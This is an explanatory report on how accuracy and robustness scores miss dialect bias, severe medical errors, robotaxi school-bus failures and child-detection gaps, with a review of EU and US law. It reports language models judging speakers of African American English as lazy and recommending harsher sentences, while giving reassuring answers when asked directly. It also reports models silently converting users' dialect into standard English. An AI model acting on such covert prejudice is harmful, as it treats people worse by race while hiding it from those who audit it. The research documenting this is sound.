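In African American English, "he be working" means that he works habitually, which is different from "he is working". A recogniser that outputs the standard phrase has changed what the speaker said. Word error rate counts this as an error only if the human transcript used for comparison has "be". If the transcriber "corrected" it to "is", the recogniser's change counts as correct, and an accurate "be" would count as an error. Lin, Tsai and colleagues describe a similar problem for people who stutter, when evaluators use transcripts that omit repetitions and pauses the speakers may want to keep.

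An engineer can meet this objection without giving up on robustness by using faithful transcripts and asking speakers what they want from the system. But more accurate transcripts won't resolve the objections about governance. Collecting more recordings is the standard remedy for an accent gap, but it can wrong the people recorded if a company takes their speech without permission. It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for an error. If one company's recogniser transcribes a customer wrongly and another company's language model then misinterprets the transcript, the customer may not know where to complain.

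### Language models and African American English

Written dialect also affects how well language models answer questions. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, built a test called ReDial from 1,216 questions about programming, mathematics, logic and planning. They hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite the questions in the dialect. Other speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that no essential information had changed. Because both versions of each question have the same right answer, a difference in subject or difficulty can't explain the gap in accuracy between them.

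The models' average pass rate was 59.7% for standard English and 52.9% for African American English. Even OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, fell from 89.2% to 86.6%.

The fall was larger for GPT-4o, from 83.2% to 71.6%, but about four-fifths of the drop came from 240 planning questions, on which the pass rate fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the researchers told GPT-4o to reason step by step, it passed 66.2% of the dialect versions of those questions, and its overall gap shrank to 4.3 points. The size of a dialect gap can therefore depend heavily on the prompt. Telling models to rephrase each question in standard English first did not close the gap and made them produce more text, which costs users more.

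Lin, Mao and colleagues also tested whether models did worse on dialect only because the text was unusual. They added typing errors to the standard questions until these were as hard for a model to predict, word by word, as the dialect versions. The larger models in this test still did worse on the dialect versions, so unfamiliar text did not fully explain the gap.

Some rewritten questions may also have been harder to interpret. When the researchers looked at common mistakes, they found unclear references to quantities in the mathematics questions and ambiguous sentence structures in the logic questions. Speakers of the dialect might understand these easily or also find them less clear than the originals. The study did not compare how well speakers answered the two versions, which would have helped settle this.

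The study describes its results as both "unfairness" and "brittleness". The paired questions directly support "brittleness", because the answers got worse when only the wording changed. Calling the results unfair also depends on the wording belonging to a group of people who should not have to change how they write to get good answers.

In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) compared models' explanations as well as their answers. They used a language model to convert 4,183 questions into African American English and gave both versions to seven models. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% on social science but only from 63.8% to 62.0% on logic puzzles. The models' explanations for the dialect versions used simpler language and more tentative words.

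Many readers would prefer simpler explanations, so they aren't necessarily worse. They would be a problem if a model left out useful detail because of a user's dialect, but a readability score can't show whether that happened. The accuracy gap is clearly a disadvantage, and it doesn't depend on the difference in style. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to pay attention to readability, the readability gap fell by about two-thirds, but the accuracy gap fell only from 10.7 points to 9.9. Combining several kinds of instruction reduced the accuracy gap to 4.8 points.

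These figures are probably less reliable than ReDial's because the questions were converted automatically. When the researchers converted them back into standard English, 93.7% kept their meaning, so some wrong answers may be due to altered questions. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

### When a model changes the dialect

Recent research has examined how models handle dialect as well as how accurately they answer. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models, the newest from 2025. Given a line in African American English and two continuations, one in the same dialect and one in standard English, the models tended to favor the standard English one. After one tweet, in which the writer refused to do the dishes, five of the six models favored the standard English continuation.

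Standard English is probably far more common in the training data, so the preference may be another effect of the long tail. But an accuracy score would miss it, because both continuations are correct. A writing assistant with this preference harms users by replacing their own way of writing. The paper cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to decide for themselves when a model uses the dialect.

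The same study used 17,479 tweets to test whether dialect changes how a model classifies the feeling in a text. The researchers translated each tweet into standard English and asked the models whether each version was positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs. Some translations may have changed the tone, so the researchers also translated the tweets back into the dialect and calculated

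$$P(\text{dialect label}=\text{standard label} \mid \text{dialect label}=\text{back-translated label})$$

This calculation includes only tweets whose label stayed the same after translation and back-translation. It was also limited to back-translations that native speakers considered natural. For Google's Gemma 3, agreement between the dialect and standard versions rose only from 84.9% to 86.6%, so translation problems probably explain little of its inconsistency. But a difference between two labels doesn't show which is wrong.

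The researchers then tried to weaken the preference for standard English without retraining the models. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on dialect text and on standard text, and added part of that difference to the model's activity as it ran. This shifted the models towards matching the user's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative method.

More dialect in a model's output is not always an improvement. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three models to write in African American English and compared the results with native speakers' usage. The models reproduced stereotypes about African Americans. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on 100 excerpts from real conversations,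 and found that a model's ability to detect the dialect did not straightforwardly carry over to its own replies. A developer who wants to serve these users well therefore has to check whether the model understands them, whether it preserves their wording, and whether its own use of the dialect is something they want.

### Covert prejudice against speakers

The strongest evidence of social bias in this area doesn't involve an accuracy gap. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 language models, the newest of them GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. In one version, the two texts had the same meaning, so only the dialect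 differed.

The models associated the dialect with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant". The researchers compared these associations with surveys of American stereotypes about African Americans that began in 1933. By their measure, the associations were more negative than the stereotypes in any of the surveys. Yet when asked directly about African Americans, most of the models gave more positive descriptions than people had in any survey.

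The same pattern appeared when the researchers asked the models to make decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The jobs they linked least with the dialect, such as professor and psychologist, require a degree. In a hypothetical murder trial, the models chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to any unusual text, much as a speech recogniser makes more errors on any unusual sound. Using noisy text and other dialects, including Appalachian English, they found that neither a general negative response to dialects nor one to non-standard text could adequately explain the results.

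Accuracy can't measure this kind of prejudice, because there is no correct answer to whether someone is lazy based on one tweet. A model could answer every ReDial question correctly in both dialects and still recommend worse jobs for people who write in one of them. Li and colleagues distinguish this dependence on group membership from uneven performance. An engineer could call it a robustness failure, since the output changes when a detail that should be irrelevant changes. That description would be useful for designing a test, but it would leave out the main objection, which is that the model treats people worse because of a trait closely tied to their race.

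The usual ways of making a model safer may also hide the problem. Hofmann and colleagues found that training with human feedback widened the gap between models' answers to direct questions about African Americans and the models' associations with the dialect. An employer who asked such a model about Black applicants could get a reassuring answer, but the model might still rank their applications lower because of how they write.

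## Rare drugs, rare diseases and other failures that can injure people

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, whether it wastes a few seconds of someone's time or puts them in hospital. Suppose people ask a medical chatbot a million questions about drugs, 99% of them about common drugs and 1% about rare ones. The chatbot gets 2% of the common-drug questions wrong, and one in 1,000 of those errors is serious, meaning that it could badly injure a patient. It gets 10% of the rare-drug questions wrong, and one in 20 of those errors is serious.

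| | Questions | Errors | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common drugs | 990,000 | 19,800 | about 20 |
| Rare drugs | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 |

Rare drugs produce about 5% of the errors but 72% of the serious ones, which the average accuracy of 97.9% doesn't show. The accuracy gap of eight percentage points draws attention to rare drugs, but only by luck. If one error in 20 were serious for common drugs and one in 1,000 for rare drugs, the average, the gap and worst-group accuracy would all be the same, but there would be about 991 serious errors instead of 70, nearly all of them about common drugs.

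Ignoring severity can also lead a developer to choose the wrong repair. Suppose the developer can either halve the error rate on rare drugs or cut the error rate on common drugs from 2% to 1.8%. The first repair prevents 500 errors, 25 of them serious, while the second prevents 1,980 errors, only two of them serious. A developer who goes by average accuracy would choose the second repair. One who goes by the gap or worst-group accuracy would choose the first, but would do so even if errors about rare drugs never hurt anyone.

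### A gap inside each drug

These figures are invented, and a real test would need a pharmacist or doctor to judge how serious each error was. A cheaper approach is to give separate scores for the kinds of question where mistakes are likely to be most dangerous. Rayeed and colleagues did this in the LABEL study, which compares a drug's indications (the conditions it treats) with its contraindications.

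They took 574 drugs from PrimeKG, a database of medical facts, and drew three indications and three contraindications at random for each. They then checked whether the drug's Wikipedia article, or any of 40 research abstracts about it, named each condition. They devoted half of the search for abstracts to papers on harms.

Popular drugs have longer articles and more research papers than obscure ones, so Rayeed and colleagues compared each drug with itself. For drug $d$, let $I_d^+$ and $I_d^-$ be the numbers of indications that the text names and omits, let $C_d^+$ and $C_d^-$ be the same for contraindications, and let $N_d$ be the total number of facts, which here is six. The odds ratio across all the drugs is

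$$OR=\frac{\sum_d I_d^+C_d^-/N_d}{\sum_d I_d^-C_d^+/N_d}$$

If two of a drug's three indications and one of its three contraindications appear in an article, that drug adds 4/6 to the ratio's numerator and 1/6 to its denominator. A ratio of 1 would mean both kinds of fact appear equally often in the texts.

| Text | Indications named | Contraindications named | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
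| Research abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Both together | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| Official US drug labels (472 drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |

The ratio of 2.19 describes what people have written about drugs and does not directly measure how often models make mistakes. To test models, Rayeed and colleagues wrote questions with five possible answers, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. They used five versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). From the smallest version to the largest, accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% to 49.8%, while accuracy on contraindications rose only from 22.2% to 27.2%. The gap grew from nine percentage points to 23, but a developer who looked only at the average would have seen steady progress.

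An evaluator who compared popular drugs with rare ones could miss this gap between indications and contraindications. If a model were right about 50% of the indications and 27% of the contraindications of every drug, popular and rare drugs would have the same score. But the evidence that the gap exists within each drug is stronger for the texts than for the models, because the questions for this test came from separate samples of 600 indications and 600 contraindications.

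A shortage of text about contraindications is a plausible cause, but probably not the only one. Even on facts that Wikipedia mentions, the largest model tested got 84.2% of indications right and 40.0% of contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that articles state a drug's uses at the start and bury its warnings in long lists. The study tested small models, so it can't show whether leading models, which are far larger, have the same gap.

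### Wrong answers and no answer

In a harder version of the test, the wrong options were diseases related to the right one, and models could also choose "Not enough information to tell". These are the results for 406 questions about contraindications.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.1% | 71.4% | 0.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.0% | 64.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.1% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
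| Granite-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 19.7% | 67.5% |

OLMo has the highest accuracy and Granite the lowest, but OLMo gives more than three times as many wrong answers as Granite. Accuracy scores count declining to answer and answering wrongly as the same failure. Granite is the safer model if patients who get no answer ask a pharmacist and patients who get a wrong answer take the drug. If nobody is available to ask, the choice is harder, because Granite gives far fewer useful warnings.

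It also matters whether a model accepts false statements or rejects true ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Guesswork?*, asked models whether medical statements were true, with three false statements for every true one. A program that always answered "false" would have scored 75%. Four of the eight model families scored lower, including Meta's Llama 3 models, which scored 68% and accepted only 39% of the true statements. When a true statement warns that a drug is dangerous for people with some disease, rejecting it is the mistake most likely to injure someone. These models are now old, but a test with the same mix of statements would still reward a habit of answering "false", even though that habit leads a model to reject true warnings.

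Official labels can partly remedy missing contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues gave three models, of 7 billion to 8 billion parameters, a passage from the drug's label instead of one from Wikipedia or the abstracts. Accuracy rose by 15.8 points, from 40.0% to 55.8%, on the 135 contraindication questions where the label named the condition. It fell by 4.9 points, from 17.1%, on the other 211. Accuracy over all 346 questions therefore rose by only about three points. Some of the fall may be harmless, since models often decline to answer when a passage doesn't contain the answer. But a company that put labels into its chatbot and advertised a 15.8-point improvement would mislead its customers.

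### Rare diseases and when to abstain

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could diagnose rare diseases from a list of findings such as seizures or short stature. They used 2,000 patient records with confirmed diagnoses and counted how often a model's first suggestion was correct. They called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than one person in 100,000.

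| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, trained for medicine | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |

None of the eight small general models in the study got more than 4.6% of the ultra-rare cases right. Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did equally well on less rare diseases, but DeepSeek was nearly four times as accurate on ultra-rare ones. A hospital that tested both models only on the less rare diseases would think them equally good.

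DeepSeek-V4-Pro saw the same findings as the small models, so at least some of the small models' mistakes were avoidable. The benefit of reasoning is smaller than it looks, because the model answered only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare cases when reasoning, and the missing cases were harder. On the cases that both versions answered, reasoning added 1.9 points. The small models' accuracy also falls less steeply when every disease, rather than every patient, counts equally. They were then about two to six times as accurate on less rare diseases as on ultra-rare ones, instead of nine to 25 times.

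A model that is usually wrong might still be useful if doctors knew when to trust it. Jiang and colleagues show that this has a limit. If a system is right about a share $p$ of all patients and endorses its answer for a share $c$ of them, then

$$\text{accuracy on endorsed patients} \le \min\left(1,\frac{p}{c}\right)$$

Llama-3.1-8B would answer correctly for 46 of 1,000 patients with ultra-rare diseases. Its 100 most confident answers could therefore include at most 46 correct ones, even if its confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. Better confidence scores couldn't raise accuracy among those 100 answers to 50%.

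In practice it did much worse than this limit. Its stated confidence varied so little that its most confident group contained 92% of the patients, and its answers were correct for 5% of them. The DeepSeek models had enough correct answers to reach 50%, and their own confidence identified reliable cases about as well as a separate diagnostic program did. So confidence can be used to decide when some systems should abstain, but a developer has to test this on rare cases, since good results on common ones don't guarantee it.

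That separate program compares a patient's findings with a profile of each disease. Its first suggestion was right for 25.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, but stricter controls for overlap between the patient records and the profiles lowered this to 5.2%. A large difference between the scores of its first and second suggestions was the best sign that the first was right. When Jiang and colleagues accepted the first suggestion only for the tenth of patients with the largest differences, it was right for about 71% of them.

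About three in ten endorsed patients would therefore get a confident wrong diagnosis, which could lead to unnecessary tests for them and their relatives. In most of these errors the program still identified the right gene, but in seven of 15 such near misses it confused a dominant disease with a recessive one, so a family could have received wrong advice about the risk to future children.

Abstention can also exclude one group of patients. The program never endorsed its answer for the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, but it did for 24.6% of patients with more than 15. Yet its first suggestion was right for 19.4% of the patients with few findings, not much below the 24.0% for patients with eight to 11. Patients on a first visit, or in clinics that don't record findings in detail, would thus never get an endorsed answer. Jiang and colleagues propose still showing doctors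 the list of possible diseases when the program abstains. They cite research in which doctors missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its prediction than when they had no model at all, because they took the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong.

### Robotaxis and school buses

Driverless cars have had a well-documented failure that neither a rarity score nor a comparison between groups would likely have found. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, but in autumn 2025, robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo repeatedly drove past such buses.

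Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of car safety. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and said the sensors for detecting pedestrians had worked throughout.

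On this account, the cause was a conflict between two parts of the software, not a shortage of training examples. A test of whether the cars detected children as well as adults would have found nothing wrong. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the NHTSA record that opened the regulator's first investigation, gives media reports as the reason.

Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. The Robot Report describes a letter in which Austin's school district counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo said its updates would solve the problem. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travelled to and from school, and Topka, who directs the regulator's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company would comply.

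NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes a later incident with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus, then sent a human assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Scoring the driving software alone would miss this failure, because a person gave the wrong answer.

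In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). This is encouraging but limited evidence, since a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

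A system can have a good average record and still do badly in rare situations. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo, when it announced the recall, said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. That could be true even if the cars were worse than people at stopping for school buses, because cars seldom encounter them.

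Waymo has since reported other slices where its cars' errors could kill someone, though these slices are not groups of people. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that could drive at speed into construction zones on freeways.

### Whether cars detect children

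On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, according to NHTSA (2026). The child had minor injuries. One collision can't show whether the software is worse at detecting children than adults, and a human driver might also have hit the child. Detection tests are better evidence, but the most detailed one is old.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs from Europe and the US. Two people labelled each pedestrian as an adult or a child, which gave 19,524 adults and 591 children. This table includes four of the detectors.

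| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 points |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 points |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 points |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 points |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 points |

All eight detectors missed significantly more children than adults. The study measured fairness by the gap between the two groups, and CSP had the smallest gap. But CSP missed nearly twice as many children as Faster R-CNN did, and seven times as many adults. Faster R-CNN is therefore the better choice for protecting children, despite its larger gap.

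Li, Chen and colleagues think children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. If they are right, engineers should work on detecting small objects, but the danger to children is the same whatever the cause.

Current robotaxis combine many images per second with other sensors, so these miss rates don't describe them. A detector that misses a child in one photograph may find the same child a moment later. Newer tests are less informative about children. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) notes that the usual datasets don't label age. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested newer detectors and used a group fairness metric to compare detection across people's poses and across which parts of their bodies were hidden. Detection worsened most when the lower body was hidden. This could matter for children, since a parked car hides more of a child than of an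 adult.

Tests of automatic braking in ordinary cars have the same shortcoming. In 2025 the US motoring association AAA tested cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years with an adult dummy crossing the road. The AASHTO Journal reports that the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night-time tests, compared with none in 2019. This result doesn't show how well the cars would avoid a child. In an earlier AAA test, described by Automotive Fleet, cars travelling at 20 miles per hour hit a child dummy 89% of the time.

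The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) does use a child dummy, but its *Front crash prevention* explains that the child runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight, while the adult crosses in the dark. A difference between the two scores could come from the lighting, the parked vehicles or the size of the dummy. The night-time test leaves out the child, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*. Parents can't learn from these ratings whether a car brakes as well for children as for adults.

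### What fairness and robustness scores miss

Evaluators can make group fairness metrics account for severity by comparing only serious errors, but the metrics would still miss failures that affect every group equally. Suppose a chatbot fails to recognise 73% of contraindications for patients of every race and sex. It satisfies accuracy parity, so a hospital that audited it only for fairness would approve it. Fairness metrics can detect the pulse oximeter's error because it is worse for patients with darker skin. If the device read too high by the same amount for everyone, the gap would disappear and more patients would be at risk.

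Fairness metrics also require someone to define the groups first. An evaluator could have compared Waymo's behaviour towards every recorded group of pedestrians without checking how its cars behaved around stopped school buses. Robustness testing suits this problem better because it can use any slice of the data, including driving on flooded roads and in construction zones.

But robustness scores don't show whether the same people suffer errors repeatedly. In the invented example, the chatbot makes 50 serious errors in 10,000 questions about rare drugs. If 10,000 people ask one question each, each has a 1 in 200 chance of a serious error. If 100 patients who depend on these drugs ask 100 questions each, the chatbot makes on average one serious error for every two patients. Worst-group accuracy is 90% in both cases.

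Mistakes in a test's labels also affect its robustness scores. In the LABEL study, people read sentences that linked a drug to one of its PrimeKG contraindications. More than 80% of the sentences were warnings or advice to take care, and only 10–11% were outright prohibitions. The contraindications section of the official drug labels named just 2.6% of the PrimeKG contraindications, although other sections named many more. Some of PrimeKG's contraindications may therefore be milder cautions. If so, the test counts a missed caution and a missed prohibition as equally bad, and a model could be marked wrong for disagreeing with a database that overstates the danger.

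Even an accurate and robust prediction can serve an unjust purpose. An insurer could use a diagnostic program to find customers with expensive rare diseases and cancel their policies. Making the program more accurate on rare diseases would raise its worst-group accuracy and help the insurer harm more people.

### Combining frequency, error rate and severity

Engineers in dangerous industries have long used hazard analysis to decide which failures to deal with first. The details vary, but the general method is to list the situations in which a failure could hurt someone and estimate three quantities for each: how often the situation arises ($f$), how often the system fails in it ($e$), and how much harm a failure does on average ($h$). The expected harm is

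$$R=\sum_s f_s\,e_s\,h_s$$

where $s$ runs over the situations. The engineers then work on the largest terms and repeat the analysis after each change.

The developer can use the same method to choose between the two chatbot repairs described earlier, but only after someone has decided how much worse a serious error is than a minor one. If a minor error counts as 1 unit of harm and a serious error as $w$ units, halving the error rate on rare drugs prevents $475+25w$ units, and the small improvement on common drugs prevents about $1{,}978+2w$. The repair to rare drugs is better if $w$ is more than about 65. Most people would probably say that an error that could badly injure someone is more than 65 times as bad as one that merely misinforms them. But that is a moral judgement, and the developer should state it openly so that others can disagree.

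The estimates can be very uncertain. In the example, serious errors about common drugs occur once in 50,000 questions. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that would take about 150,000 questions without a serious error. Waymo's recall report gives 12 citations but not the number of stopped school buses its cars encountered, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

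Hazard analysis also covers only situations someone has thought of. An analyst might have listed "fails to see a school bus" but overlooked a car that sees the bus, stops and then drives on to get out of the bus's way. The Austin incident in January shows why the list should include the people who operate the system. Reports of near misses can fill some of these gaps, and Waymo found the first known school-bus incident by monitoring its own cars.

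Adding up the harm can hide an unfair distribution, so an analyst should also report the risk to each group. A question about a rare drug carries a 1 in 200 risk of a serious error, compared with 1 in 50,000 for a common drug. That risk is 250 times as high for rare drugs, but the accuracy gap shows only that errors are five times as frequent.

The analyst also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison is reasonable for deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road at all, but it is a poor reason to leave a known fault in place. A company can correct the software in thousands of cars within days, which nobody can do with human drivers.

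## What the choice of word changes in law, funding and practice

A company can carry out a whole hazard analysis without using the word "bias", and people who disagree about the word could still agree about the error rates, the likely harm and the repair. But some laws and funding rules attach consequences to the word, so the same accuracy gap can bring different duties, or different risks for the person studying it, depending on how someone else classifies it.

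### Bias and accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts most of its technical duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many AI medical devices and software that employers use to screen job applicants. *Article 10* (Future of Life Institute) gives the current rules on data, which cover bias, and *Article 15* (European Commission) gives the rules on accuracy and robustness.

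| | Article 10 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The data for training and testing the system | The system's performance |
| Trigger | Possible biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination | None beyond being a high-risk system |
| Main duty | Look for such biases and take "appropriate" measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and state the accuracy in the instructions |
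| Groups | The data must suit the people or groups the system is meant for | No mention |

The appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Recital 74*. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* argues that the Act doesn't clearly define accuracy or robustness. The paper also lists bias mitigation as one way to comply with Article 15, so engineers may separate the two articles less sharply than the table does.

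Under Article 15 alone, a developer could declare only an average accuracy, even if accuracy differed between subgroups as much as in the bulldog example. Article 13, which covers instructions for use, partly closes this loophole by requiring developers to give the system's performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate". The Act therefore requires some subgroup figures without calling the differences bias.

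Both articles would cover a dialect gap if the speech recogniser were part of a program for scoring job interviews. Errors that kept speakers of a dialect from getting jobs could amount to illegal discrimination, because dialect is often linked to ethnic origin. The same recogniser in a phone's dictation feature would usually not be high-risk, so neither article would apply, even if the gap were called bias.

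A rare-drug gap in prescribing software would probably count as a bias under Article 10, because it can injure patients and the article doesn't require the victims to belong to a protected group. But the Act never defines "bias", so a company could take the narrow view and argue that the gap is only an accuracy problem. It would still have to use representative data and reach an appropriate accuracy, but it would avoid the specific duty to look for the gap and mitigate it.

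Neither article covers an accuracy gap between dog breeds. Article 10 is about harm to persons, and software that reads dogs' X-rays is not high-risk because EU law on medical devices covers only devices for humans.

Calling an accuracy gap bias may matter most when a developer needs sensitive data. EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, health and some other traits, so a developer may have no legal right to record speakers' ethnicity. Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives developers of high-risk systems limited permission to use such data when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and developers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

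This permission is older than Article 4a, but a 2026 amendment extended it to companies that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the extension on the grounds that biases can also arise in those systems and that detecting them is a substantial public interest. The developer of the dictation feature may therefore use ethnicity data to look for a gap, but is not required to.

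Article 15 contains no such permission. A developer who wanted ethnicity data for a "robustness test" would need another legal basis, although a regulator would presumably care more about what the test did than about what it was called.

Neither article applies yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The European Commission may also limit the duties for some products if other EU laws protect people equally well.

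The amendment passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Its drafters blamed late technical standards for making compliance harder than expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only gives the EU more time. Until the postponed rules take effect, job applicants whose dialect a program misunderstands have to rely on older discrimination and privacy laws.

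### Which groups US law protects

US discrimination law covers specific traits. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and other laws add age and disability. Congress chose these traits largely because employers, landlords and officials had long used them to exclude people. A law against treating any two groups differently would be unworkable, since every hiring test favours some people over others.

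Under Title VII, a court would look at what happened to the applicants, because an accuracy gap is not in itself illegal. If a recogniser garbled Black applicants' answers and the employer rejected more of them as a result, those applicants could claim disparate impact. Under that principle, established in the Griggs case about high school diplomas, a practice can be unlawful without intent to discriminate.

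Dialect is not on the list of protected characteristics, but it can be closely tied to race or national origin. Other laws may also help. In 1979 a federal judge applied a law about language barriers in education and ordered the schools in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to take account of the home language of pupils who spoke African American English.

Needing a rare drug does not by itself put someone in a protected group. Some people who need one have a disability, so disability law may cover them. If the drug treated sickle cell disease, which in the US mainly affects Black people, the accuracy gap could also be a racial one. Discrimination law can therefore treat two equally rare drugs differently even when their accuracy gaps are the same size. This looks arbitrary to someone who cares only about injuries, but injured patients can also sue under malpractice and product liability law, which don't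 depend on the victim's group.

A dog can't bring a discrimination claim. The law treats dogs as property, so any claim would be the owner's, for deception or negligence.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Title VII did not change, so applicants can still sue, but they can expect less help from the government.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

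In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on a protected trait. The listed traits included limited proficiency in English, so a large accuracy gap between accents in a hiring program might have counted, but a gap between drugs or breeds would not have.

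The law never took effect. Legislators had already delayed it to 30 June 2026 when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it in April. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Three days later a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

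On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI law. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and drops both the duty of care (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026) and the concept of algorithmic discrimination (Byte Back, 2026).

Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, summarises Colorado's new requirements. Companies must tell people when they use automated technology to help make important decisions about them. Someone who gets a bad outcome can ask for more information, correct inaccurate data and request a human review. Developers and users are still liable if they break the state's existing anti-discrimination law.

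The bill also dealt with accuracy gaps without naming them. The version of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) that the Senate amended on 6 May required developers to tell their customers about a system's "known limitations". These would presumably include a high error rate on one dialect if the developer had measured it. But a developer who never tested the dialect would have nothing to report, whereas the 2024 law would also have covered reasonably foreseeable risks. So when the bill dropped "discrimination", it also weakened the developer's duty from taking care to prevent a problem to disclosing it.

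### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges medical devices by their safety and effectiveness, so it can ask how well a device works in a subgroup without deciding whether anyone has suffered discrimination. Its January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI recommended that developers report performance for relevant subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age and race.

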